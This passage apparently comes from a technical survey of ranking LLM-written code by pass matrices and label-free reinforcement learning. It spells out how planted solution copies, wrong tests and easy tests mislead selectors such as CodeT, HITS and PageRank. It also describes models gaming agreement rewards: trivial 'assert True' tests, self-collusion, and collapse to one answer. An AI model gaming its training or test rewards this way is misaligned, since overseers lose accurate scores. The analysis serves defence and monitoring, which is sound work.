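Copies don't affect the pass count. With four solutions of C's type, CodeT's plain product already ranks them above A, by 8 to 6, while HITS still ranks A first. With five such solutions, HITS ranks C above A by 1 to 0.97, and with ten, by 1 to 0.67.

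PageRank resists copies because each test divides its vote among the solutions that pass it. When there are five solutions of C's type, C's score falls from 76% of A's to 69%. The same division makes PageRank the easiest rule to manipulate by adding tests. If the attacker adds a program that always returns 0 and two tests that wrongly expect 0, the program scores 36% higher than A, although it fails all the original tests.

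An attacker who adds both copies and tests needs fewer of each. One extra copy of C and one extra test like t4 are enough to mislead HITS, SRank and both versions of CodeT. For example, CodeT's plain product for C is then 3 × 3 = 9, against 6.

The attacker's programs don't need to resemble a real attempt at the task either. Three programs that return 0 and three tests that expect 0 form a separate group with a HITS eigenvalue of 9, compared with 8.23 for the original graph. After 50 rounds, A's score is less than 2% of theirs. The group is equivalent to a link farm, a set of web pages that exist only to link to one another.

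Two of the HumanEval problems described earlier show how large an attack on a realistic pool would have to be. In the bank-balance problem, 79 correct programs passed 248 tests and six wrong ones passed 255. An attacker would need to add 69 copies of the wrong program for CodeT's square-root score to rank it first. In the problem about removing vowels, the correct group led by only 947 to 941, so one more test that only the wrong group passed would have reversed the result.

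### Tests that everything passes

An attacker can also do harm with correct tests. For example, all five solutions pass a test with input [3, 8] and expected output 3.

Adding an easy test doesn't change the ranking by pass count, but it can change CodeT's. If the attacker has already added one copy of C, the plain product gives a 6 to 6 tie, and one easy test puts C ahead by 9 to 8. If the score uses the square root of the number of solutions, it takes three easy tests to put C ahead. As more easy tests are added, the ratio between the groups' test counts approaches 1, so the number of solutions increasingly decides the result.

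HITS gives easy tests the highest scores. With ten of them added to the original example, each scores 1, compared with 0.81 for t1 and 0.61 for t2 and t3. C's score rises from 0.47 to 0.93 times A's score. The ranking stays the same, but a selector that abstains when the scores are close might now select nothing.

A filter that removes tests passed by every solution stops working if an attacker submits one program that always crashes, because no test then has a perfect pass rate. Centring the columns, or multiplying by *p<sub>j</sub>*(1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*) as ACES-C does, is safer because a test that 199 of 200 solutions pass gets almost no weight. If test writers are rewarded for centrality, writing easy tests is also the simplest way to earn that reward, which is one reason to reward tests for catching planted bugs instead.

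### Why no symmetric score is safe

Each rule in the table has a weakness, and a better formula can't remove all of them. Suppose the attacker adds just one test and one program to the original example. Test t5 pairs the input [9, 9, 4] with the output 9, and program F returns the maximum.

| Solution | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
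| C, D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Swapping A, B, E, t2 and t3 with C, D, F, t4 and t5 now leaves the table unchanged, so any rule that ignores vertex names must give A and C the same score. Comparing the programs' outputs directly doesn't help, because the swap also preserves the pattern of agreement between them.

The general problem is the Sybil attack, in which one party creates many false identities. According to *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026), Cheng and Friedman proved in 2005 that no symmetric reputation function can withstand this attack, but some asymmetric ones can. A function is symmetric if renaming the vertices doesn't change their scores. The impossibility result holds even if the attacker can add only one vertex (Loiseau, *Network Economics*, 2016).

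The theorem concerns networks in which participants rate one another, where a false identity shares the trust its creator already receives. Copying is easier on a pass matrix because a copied program keeps all its edges. But in a pass count, one solution doesn't affect another's score, so the rule can be symmetric and still be unaffected by copies. The mirrored table shows that the pass count is vulnerable to an attacker who also writes tests.

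Farach-Colton, Farach-Colton and colleagues (2018) study the same problem for web pages in *Graph Ranking and the Cost of Sybil Defense*. In their model, a spammer can create pages and change their links for free, but has to pay to take over existing pages and can't take over trusted ones. HITS and ordinary PageRank have no spam resistance in this model, meaning the spammer can gain rank without paying.

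*Improved Distortion and Spam Resistance for PageRank* (Farach-Colton, Goldberg and colleagues, 2018), an earlier version of this work, gives a short proof that trusted pages are necessary. If a graph consists of two identical, unconnected copies of the web, any ranking gives at least half of the total score to one of them. Without trusted pages, that copy could be the spammer's.

These results measure the total score of all the spammer's pages, but a selector only has to rank the right solution first. PageRank can therefore have no spam resistance by that measure and still rank A above any number of copies of C.

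*The Consensus Trap* proves a similar limit for voting on final answers. If a rule treats all agents and all answers alike, and usually picks the correct answer when two of five agents push the same wrong one, it must usually fail when three do, because the second case is the first with the two answers swapped. The paper proposes letting the agents take turns extending one chain of reasoning, so that a minority can point out an error before the group settles on an answer. This method uses information that a vote discards, and it substantially improved accuracy when most agents had instructions to favour a wrong answer. The experiments covered mathematics and logic problems, not pass matrices.

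### Peer prediction: paying for surprising agreement

Peer prediction is meant to make honest reporting worthwhile when nobody can check the reports. Suppose half the solutions in a pool are correct, and two judges independently examine each one. Each judge approves a correct solution with probability 0.85 and an incorrect one with probability 0.45. These probabilities come from Loiseau's example about product quality.

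Rewarding judges whenever they agree would encourage lying. If one judge thinks a solution is faulty, the other still approves it with probability 0.54, so the first judge is more likely to match the other by approving the solution than by rejecting it.

Peer prediction instead pays each judge according to how well their report predicts the other judge's. Loiseau uses a logarithmic scoring rule, which can be written relative to the usual rate of each report:

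$$\text{payment} = \ln\frac{P(\text{other's report} \mid \text{own report})}{P(\text{other's report})}$$

Both probabilities come from the assumptions above, not from the judges. The payments are:

| Own report | Other judge approves | Other judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.09 | −0.19 |
| Reject | −0.19 | 0.28 |

Agreeing on a rejection earns a larger reward because rejections are rarer. A judge who thinks a solution is faulty now has an expected reward of 0.03 for rejecting it and −0.04 for approving it. A judge who thinks the solution is correct also has a higher expected reward for approving it than for rejecting it.

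Honesty is therefore a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither judge can gain by lying while the other is honest. This guarantee depends on knowing the probabilities and on the judges' errors being independent given whether the solution is correct. If both judges always approve, or both always reject, neither can gain by changing alone, so these are equilibria too.

Judges who can coordinate have a good reason to choose these two equilibria, although Loiseau calls them less likely. With the payments above, two honest judges earn an average of 0.015 per solution. Without examining any solutions, two judges who always approve earn 0.09, and two who always reject earn 0.28.

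Multi-task versions of peer prediction can remove this reward by subtracting the rate at which judges' reports on different solutions agree. Judges who always give the same report then earn nothing. Judges can still earn a reward by coordinating on an irrelevant feature that varies between solutions, for example by approving only long programs. Judges who misread the task in the same way are also rewarded, even without coordinating.

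*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies peer prediction to evaluating and training language models. It scores a model's answer by how much it helps other models, called experts, predict a third participant's answer. The resulting ranking can also provide training data. The paper reports that the method is effective and resists deception. Uninformative equilibria matter more for training than for a single evaluation, because a model that learns from the score has many chances to discover answers that are predictable but uninformative.

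### Merging duplicates and capping sources

The simplest defence against copies is to merge them before scoring. Merging programs with identical text has little downside, but an attacker can avoid it by renaming a variable. Merging programs with identical behaviour is harder to avoid, but it discards the evidence CodeT relies on. Every group then contains one solution, so CodeT's score becomes the pass count, which did much worse than CodeT on HumanEval with one of the weaker Codex models.

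If we merge tests that exactly the same solutions pass, any number of tests like t4 count as one. But t2 and t3 also merge, which leaves A and C tied at two tests each.

A cap limits each source's influence without removing all the repetition. Suppose one model wrote A and C, another wrote B and E, and the attacker wrote D and all the extra copies. If CodeT counts the sources in each group instead of the solutions, A's group and C's group have two sources each. A's group then wins 6 to 4, however many copies the attacker adds.

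The cap only works if the attacker can't pose as several sources. With two more false identities, C's group has four sources and wins by 8 to 6. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* cites Douceur's result that, except under unrealistic assumptions, such Sybil attacks can't be prevented without a central authority that vouches for identities. A company that calls a few known models through its own accounts has such an authority, but an open pool of contributors may not.

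Capping also discards useful information. If a model writes the correct program 90 times and a wrong one twice, both groups get the same support. When one model is the only source of solutions, every group gets the same support, so the ranking depends only on the pass count.

### Separating test writers from solution writers

The pass count is a good choice if the attacker can write only solutions, while cluster size and soft MBR-exec are safer if the attacker can write only tests. Using different sources for solutions and tests also rules out attacks in which one party combines copies with false tests. However, the best test writer may also be the best programmer, and this separation prevents it from doing both jobs.

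A weaker form of separation lets every source write both solutions and tests, but ignores a source's tests when scoring its own solutions. *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for model judges by leaving the scores that models give themselves out of its ranking. It uses the same design as PeerRank, with 12 models and 420 questions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions with known answers, scores from other models correlated with accuracy at 0.904, compared with 0.538 for self-scores.

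Those models were biased, not deliberately dishonest. Ignoring self-scores doesn't stop two sources from supporting each other, and it can fail even when only one source is dishonest. If the attacker writes D and three tests like t4, those tests don't count for D. But C, an honest mistake from another model, still passes all three and beats A by 4 to 3.

### EigenTrust and trusted tests

The remaining defence breaks the symmetry by treating some vertices as trusted from the start. EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina introduced in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, does this for computers that share files. Each peer *i* rates the peers from which it has downloaded files and divides one unit of trust among them, giving peer *j* the share *c<sub>ij</sub>*. The trust scores *t* then follow

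$$t_{\text{new}} = (1-a)\,C^\top t + a\,p$$

where *C* is the table of shares and *p* divides one unit among a few pre-trusted peers, such as those of the network's designers. This is PageRank with a restart that always returns to a pre-trusted peer. A group of malicious peers can trust only one another, but some of the score leaves the group in every round.

In simulations with 60 ordinary good peers and three pre-trusted ones, Kamvar and colleagues added malicious peers until they made up as much as 70% of the network. When the malicious peers acted individually, only about 10% of downloads were fake, mostly because of good peers' mistakes. In a subtler attack, some malicious peers share genuine files to earn trust, then pass that trust to peers that share fakes. Donato, Paniccia and colleagues found that EigenTrust withstood three kinds of coalition but did poorly against one that combined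 two types of malicious peer. The equivalent on a solution-test graph would be a source that earns a good reputation with correct tests and then adds a few wrong ones.

A trusted test can serve as the restart point for PageRank on the mirrored table. The last row uses a method from Farach-Colton and colleagues, which runs PageRank once from each trusted vertex and keeps the lowest score for each solution:

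| Restart at | A and B | E | C and D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All vertices equally | 1 | same as F | 1 | same as E |
| t1 | 1 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.42 |
| t2 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| t1 and t2, lowest score | 1 | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

Trusting t1 doesn't help choose between A and C, because both pass it. Trusting t2 does, but it also gives E a high score for passing t2 by luck. Taking the lowest score corrects this. *MeritRank* (2022) describes the same tradeoff for reputation networks, where restarting at a chosen vertex limits Sybil attacks but makes the scores less accurate. In *Flow-based reputation* (2012), adding more pre-trusted users made the scores more robust.

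For programs, discarding every solution that fails a trusted test is simpler and stronger than restarting at trusted vertices. Failing a correct test proves that a program is wrong, at least when each input has a single right output, whereas a trusted peer's opinion is only evidence. Discarding every solution that fails t1 or t2 leaves only A and B, however many copies and false tests the attacker has added. Restarting at trusted vertices is more useful when the edges are uncertain, as with claims and model judges.

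Somebody has to write the trusted tests and keep them secret, since an attacker who knows them can write a program that passes them but fails on other inputs. EigenTrust's pre-trusted peers can similarly keep their status secret. Kamvar and colleagues also warn against choosing a pre-trusted peer that belongs to a malicious group. A mistake in a trusted test is at least as harmful. If t4 were trusted, filtering with it would discard every correct solution.

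## Using the ranking to repair code and train models

So far, the rankings have been used to choose among existing outputs. Developers can also use the same scores to select which programs a model should rewrite or which outputs it should learn to produce more often. Both uses change the outputs to raise their scores, whether or not the outputs become more correct. Training that rewards agreement pushes the model towards the copies and easy tests that an attacker would add on purpose, even though the model has no intent to deceive.

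### CoSPlay: repairing solutions and tests together

CoSPlay, a system by Hu, Liu and colleagues, rewrites solutions and tests without changing the model. It uses 16 of each. To get demanding tests, the model first drafts solution plans in plain language and lists ways each plan could fail. Half of the test inputs come from these lists and half directly from the problem statement. The model then works out the expected output for each input four times, and CoSPlay keeps the test only if at least three answers agree.

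CoSPlay runs every solution on every test and goes through these steps up to five times, updating the pass matrix after each one:

1. Replace every solution that fails all the tests.
2. Among the tests that some but not all solutions pass, take the one with the fewest passes and have the model write a different test.
3. Among the same kind of tests, take the one with the most passes and have the model repair each solution that fails it.
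4. Replace the tests that every solution passes or none does.

At the end, it picks the solution with the highest pass count. If several tie, it compares their outputs on new inputs and picks from the group with the most agreement.

Step 2 targets a test that may share a rare mistake with the few solutions that pass it. Step 3 needs a test that is probably right and that some solutions pass and others fail. In the running example, step 2 would correctly replace t4, which only C and D pass, and step 3 would correctly use t1 to repair E.

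With two more solutions like C, four solutions pass t4 but only three pass each of t2 and t3, so step 2 replaces a correct test. Step 3 again uses t1 to repair E. Every solution now passes t1, so step 4 replaces it. Unless the new tests change the order, t4 soon becomes the best-supported test that still separates the solutions, and CoSPlay asks the model to "repair" the correct solutions A and B until they return 7 for [7, 7, 2]. The repair loop can therefore remove correct programs from the pool, which a selector can't do even when it picks the wrong one.

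Hu, Liu and colleagues derive how good the tests must be for pass counts to be informative. Let ρ be the share of correct tests, and let θ<sub>1</sub> and θ<sub>0</sub> again be the chances that an incorrect solution passes a correct test and a wrong one. A correct solution passes a random test with probability ρ, and an incorrect one with probability θ<sub>1</sub>ρ + θ<sub>0</sub>(1 − ρ). The correct solution has the advantage if

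$$\rho > \frac{\theta_0}{1-\theta_1+\theta_0}$$

With the earlier values of 0.4 and 0.1, at least about 14% of the tests must be correct. Judging tests by the solutions that pass them is easier, because any share of correct solutions is enough if θ<sub>1</sub> is at least as large as θ<sub>0</sub>. Both results assume that the outputs err independently, so they may not hold when outputs share a misreading.

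### How much of the gain came from better tests

The table shows the percentage of problems solved across 1,345 contest problems. CURE is a model of the same size, trained with trusted tests.

| Method | 7B models | 14B models |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, choosing by pass count | 22.1 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct with CoSPlay | 33.2 | 42.0 |
| CURE, choosing by pass count | 32.9 | 41.8 |
| CURE with CoSPlay | 38.6 | 46.2 |

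For the 7B Qwen model, the share of correct tests rose from 14.6% to 78.3%, but that of correct solutions rose only from 19.0% to 23.3%. When Hu, Liu and colleagues used CoSPlay's tests to choose among the model's original solutions, accuracy was already 31.9%. Better tests therefore account for almost 10 of the 11 percentage points gained, although the repaired solutions helped to produce those tests.

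With the 14B version of CURE, however, CoSPlay improved the result even though the share of correct tests fell slightly, from 82.4% to 80.1%. Repair also isn't always the best use of computation. On LiveBench, the easiest of the four benchmarks, choosing among 256 ordinary samples from the 14B Qwen model beat CoSPlay.

### ZeroCoder: turning a pass matrix into rewards

Reinforcement learning changes the model itself. It samples several outputs, gives each a reward, and adjusts the model to make the outputs with above-average rewards more likely. For code, the rewards usually come from trusted tests. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ZeroCoder*, take them from a selector instead. One model alternates between writing solutions and writing tests:

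1. The model samples eight responses in each role, and ZeroCoder runs the solutions on the tests.
2. A selector such as the pass count, CodeT or B⁴ picks a consensus set.
3. Each solution in the set gets a reward of 1, and the others get 0.
4. ZeroCoder draws one solution from the set at random and makes mutants of it, which are copies with small deliberate changes. A test earns a reward if the chosen solution passes it and the mutants fail it.

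The reward for a test is

$$r = \mathbf{1}[\text{chosen solution passes}] + \lambda \times (\text{share of mutants that fail})$$

with a penalty of 1 if the test can't run. The weight λ rises from 1 to 1.5 during training, so that the model learns to write valid tests before it concentrates on demanding ones.

Without the second term, a test containing only `assert True` would earn the full reward, because every program passes it. Mutants lower the reward for such a test. If A returns the item at position −2 of the sorted distinct values, one mutant might return the item at position −1, which is the maximum. The test t1 exposes this mutant because the maximum of [1, 2, 3] is 3, while `assert True` exposes no mutants. When Fan and colleagues removed the mutation term from their best version, the 7B model's average score on code generation fell from 42.2% to 35.3%.

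As printed, the formula also rewards a test that fails on everything. Such a test gets none of the first term but all of the second, so it scores at least as high as `assert True`. The evaluation evidently doesn't count failures this way, since only 17.5% of the smallest model's tests on LiveCodeBench were correct, yet their mutation score was 3.0%. Granting the second term only when the unmodified solution passes the test would fix the reward.

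### Filtering problems by matrix rank

If all eight solutions to a problem get the same reward, none is above average and the model learns nothing from them. ZeroCoder therefore filters problems before training by the rank of each problem's pass matrix. The rank is the number of linearly independent rows. A matrix of zeros has rank 0, and a matrix of ones has rank 1. The running example has rank 3 because its three distinct rows are linearly independent.

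Requiring a rank of at least 2 kept 990 to 1,396 of the 5,000 training problems, depending on the model. Fan and colleagues found that this filter worked better than no filter. A minimum rank of 4 kept only 217 to 428 problems and gave worse results.

Rank measures variety, not correctness. Adding the wrong tests t5 and t6 to the example leaves the rank at 3, even though the wrong group then wins. The filter can also discard useful problems. If A and B passed every test and the other solutions failed every test, the matrix would separate the two groups perfectly but have a rank of only 1.

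### Selector drift

A selector that suits the model at the start of training may not suit it later, a problem Fan and colleagues call selector drift. The pass count needs reliable tests, CodeT needs correct solutions to be fairly common, and the settings *a* and *b* in B⁴ reflect fixed assumptions about both. Training changes the solutions and the tests, so these assumptions can become less accurate.

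At successive checkpoints, the researchers used 300 randomly chosen training problems to calculate the noise rate, which is the share of selected solutions that failed the official tests. With fixed selectors, the noise rate fluctuated and sometimes rose during training.

The noise rate depends on the pool as well as the selector. It is 100% whenever no solution in the pool is correct, and it can fall when the model improves even if the selector does not. Comparing the noise rate of the selected solutions with that of solutions picked at random from the same pool would separate the two effects.

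Fan and colleagues counter drift by recalibrating B⁴ before every training step. Their version, DyB⁴, tries 80 combinations of *a* and *b* on ten problems with trusted solutions and tests, and keeps the one that most often selects a correct solution. Its noise rate stayed below those of the fixed selectors.

With ten problems, there are only 11 possible success rates, so many of the 80 combinations must tie. Using 50 or 100 problems still worked no better. Recalibration took 2% of the training time, filling in the pass matrices took 48%, and the mutants took 36%.

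### ZeroCoder's results by selector

The table shows average code-generation scores in percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, which scored 34.7% before training. In the last column, every selector had access to the same ten labelled problems. Some of the training rewards came from the trusted answers to those problems.

| Selector | No labels | Ten labelled problems |
|---|---|---|
| Pass count | 35.1 | 36.1 |
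| CodeT | 36.3 | 37.4 |
| B⁴, *b* = 10,000 | 39.8 | 37.1 |
| B⁴, *b* = 100,000 | 36.3 | 35.0 |
| DyB⁴ | – | 42.2 |

Fan and colleagues report that the best label-free selector produced a relative gain of 14.5% over the untrained model. The other three selectors gained only 1% to 5%, and someone training without labels would not know which of the four to choose. DyB⁴ gained 21.6%. The fairest comparison for DyB⁴ is CodeT in the same column, and DyB⁴ beat CodeT by 4.8 points.

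Some of these differences may be noise. B⁴ with *b* = 10,000 scored 2.7 points lower with the ten labelled problems than without them, although extra trusted rewards should not lower the score. Repeated training runs would show how much the scores vary by chance.

Training with trusted solutions and tests for every problem gave 43.2%, only 1 point more than DyB⁴. All versions trained for just 150 steps, so 43.2% isn't the limit of what trusted rewards could achieve.

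Fan and colleagues also trained the model to write only solutions, not tests. The average score fell to 31.1% with a fixed set of tests and 32.9% with new tests generated during training. They take this as evidence that the two skills must improve together. But these baselines rewarded a solution only if it passed every test, which is harsh when many tests are wrong. If each of eight tests had a 69% chance of being correct, all eight would be correct only about 5% of the time. A baseline that kept the selector but didn't train the test writer would be a better comparison.

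### Rewarding majority outputs on generated inputs

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) avoids wrong expected outputs by generating only the inputs for its tests. The method trains the model on the same unlabelled problems that the model has to solve. The model writes ten inputs for each problem, and the method adds any example inputs from the problem statement. The method then runs 16 programs on these inputs and scores each program by the share of inputs on which it returns the most common output for that input.

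On the four inputs of the running example, A and B score 1, E scores 3/4, and C and D score 1/4. With two more solutions like C, the scores become 1 for C and D, 1/4 for A and B, and 0 for E.

Xu and colleagues checked the scores against hidden tests on LiveCodeBench. For Qwen3-4B, 92.0% of programs that scored 0.5 or less were wrong, but so were 44.2% of those with a perfect score. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 91.3% and 51.9%. They conclude that low agreement is good evidence of an error, but high agreement doesn't guarantee that a program is correct.

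Much of this asymmetry arises because about 74% of Qwen3-4B's programs failed, which makes it easier to find a group that is nearly all wrong than one that is nearly all right. A low score divided the odds that a program was correct by about 4, and a perfect score multiplied them by about 3.6, so the two scores were about equally strong evidence. The asymmetry could reverse for a model that is usually right.

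Their training method, ERPO, uses the scores only to discourage programs. It ignores the top half of each group of 16 and makes the lower-scoring programs less likely. It also penalises the model if its entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next tokens, rises above a set limit. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on LiveCodeBench:

| Training reward | pass@1 | pass@16 |
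|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.0% | 34.4% |
| Reward agreement directly | 27.8% | 30.9% |
| Penalise every score below one half | 25.7% | 39.4% |
| ERPO | 36.7% | 46.3% |
| Trusted example tests | 33.8% | 35.4% |

Rewarding agreement directly made single answers slightly better but reduced the variety of solutions, so pass@16 fell. Penalising low scores without limiting entropy made outputs too varied. With Qwen3-8B, entropy grew uncontrollably after about 50 steps and the model collapsed.

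ERPO improved both measures and raised average pass@1 on three other benchmarks from 13.8% to 25.4%. It also beat training on trusted example tests, but that baseline used an ordinary update rule, so the comparison doesn't show that agreement is a better signal than trusted tests. Applying ERPO's rule to the trusted tests would help show which signal is better.

Xu and colleagues also describe a failure on a task that asks for 1 + *N* + *N*² + … + *N*<sup>*M*</sup>, or "inf" if the sum exceeds 10<sup>9</sup>. All 16 programs agreed on all ten generated inputs, but two were wrong. For *N* = 2 and *M* = 29, those two printed the sum, 1,073,741,823, instead of "inf". The generated inputs included *M* = 20 and *M* = 30, but none fell in the narrow range where the programs differ.

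ERPO neither rewards nor penalises such programs. It also doesn't protect a correct minority. In the example with extra copies of C's mistake, A and B have low scores, so training would make them less likely.

### Collapse when a model trains on its own majority vote

Most of the evidence on longer training comes from mathematics and science questions, where agreement means giving the same final answer. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses the model's majority answer as the label and updates it as the model changes. According to the paper, this should help as long as the majority vote is more accurate than a single sample. That condition can hold on average but fail on many questions, as it did for the GSM8K problems where correct samples were in the minority.

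Suppose the model gives its most common answer to a question with probability *p*, and each sample earns 1 if it matches the majority and 0 otherwise. With many samples, the average reward is *p*. The common answer's reward is 1 − *p* above average, and every other answer's reward is *p* below it. Each update therefore makes the common answer more likely, until *p* reaches 1. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a similar result, which holds whether the common answer is right or wrong.

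The model can also earn the reward by giving the same answer to every question. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B on science questions with a majority-vote reward. By step 846, the model answered 0 both to a question about preparing a sugar solution and to one about the maximum speed of a wheel, even though it had worked out the correct answers in its reasoning. All the samples agreed, so the reward was the maximum of 1.

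*How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) compared majority-vote rewards with rewards from trusted answers. The two performed about equally well at first, but then training with majority-vote rewards collapsed. The researchers varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the number of samples per question and the penalty for moving away from the original model. These changes affected when training collapsed but almost never prevented it. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

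ZeroCoder and ERPO each trained for 150 steps. Steps differ in size between studies, so the step counts aren't directly comparable, but neither result shows that the method would stay stable in a much longer run. Running code doesn't rule out the same kind of collapse, because if every program returned 0 on every input, all of them would get a perfect agreement score.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) is more optimistic about majority-vote rewards and tries to explain why training with them can track training with trusted rewards. According to the paper, it is still unclear when label-free training works. Some gains in earlier studies came from spurious rewards, or from models having already seen the benchmark's answers. An improvement over the untrained model therefore doesn't prove that the model learned anything from agreement. Training a second copy of the model with random rewards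 is a useful control.

### Trusted answers in "label-free" training

Some systems that seem to learn from their own tests use trusted answers during training. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) introduced CURE, in which one model writes solutions and tests and learns from running them against each other. But CURE rewards each solution by the number of trusted tests it passes. It also uses the trusted tests to decide which solutions are correct, then rewards a generated test if correct solutions pass it and incorrect ones fail. Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Generation*, point out that CURE's main setting needs trusted tests but not trusted solutions.

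*Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) trains separate models to write code and tests. If one model does both jobs and can see the code while writing the tests, it can earn easy rewards by writing trivial tests, which the paper calls self-collusion. In Code-A1, the test writer earns more when the code fails, so trivial tests no longer earn it easy rewards. It could instead write tests that no program can pass, so Code-A1 runs every test input through a trusted solution and corrects wrong expected outputs. The system can do without human-written tests only because it has a trusted solution to every training problem.

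A method can also have a hidden dependency on its test inputs. *Majority Voting for Code Generation* compares programs by how well their outputs agree, and also uses this agreement as a training reward. Its experiments use the benchmark's own test inputs but not the expected outputs, and *Test-Time Self-Play* (2026) notes that the voting rule needs those inputs. Well-chosen inputs are valuable even without the answers, because they may cover edge cases that generated inputs miss.

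| System | Trusted information in the training rewards |
|---|---|
| CURE, main setting | Tests for every problem |
| Code-A1 | A solution to every problem |
| *Majority Voting for Code Generation* | Test inputs without outputs |
| ZeroCoder with DyB⁴ | Solutions and tests for ten problems |
| ZeroCoder with a fixed selector | None |
| ERPO | None |

Labels can also influence the last two systems through their settings. The priors in B⁴ came partly from measurements with trusted solutions. Xu and colleagues compared three entropy limits on LiveCodeBench's hidden tests before fixing one for all their experiments. Training with any of the three improved on the untrained model, so this choice probably has only a small effect on the results.

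Liang and colleagues recommend recording separately what information a system uses in training, in generating outputs and in evaluation. They also recommend doing this for each version of a system, since one paper can include both label-free and supervised versions.

### What to monitor during training

The training reward can't reveal its own failure, because it is highest when every sample agrees. A trainer needs other measurements at regular checkpoints:

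| Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| pass@1 and pass@16 on held-out problems | pass@16 falls, even if pass@1 rises |
| Accuracy of rewarded solutions on labelled problems | Agreement rises but accuracy doesn't |
| Accuracy of a random solution from the same pools | The selector's lead over it shrinks |
| Correct tests, and mutants that the tests catch | One improves at the expense of the other |
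| Entropy | It falls quickly or keeps rising |
| Final answers or outputs across problems | Unrelated problems get the same answer |

The fourth row matters even when training seems to go well, because the mutation score alone doesn't measure whether the tests are correct. With the B⁴ selector, which gave the best label-free result, the 7B model's mutation score on LiveCodeBench rose from 6.2% to 20.1%, but the share of correct tests fell from 84.4% to 75.2%.

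The last two rows require no labels, so they are worth checking at every step. The other rows need trusted tests or solutions for far more than the ten problems that were enough to recalibrate B⁴. At a success rate of 50%, the margin of error is about 31 percentage points with ten problems and about 6 points with 300. The problems used for recalibration also shouldn't be used for monitoring, because the selector's settings already depend on their answers.

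The trainer should save checkpoints throughout the run and set a stopping rule in advance, such as stopping when held-out accuracy has fallen at two checkpoints in a row. The final score should come from problems that were not used for training, recalibration or choosing the checkpoint.
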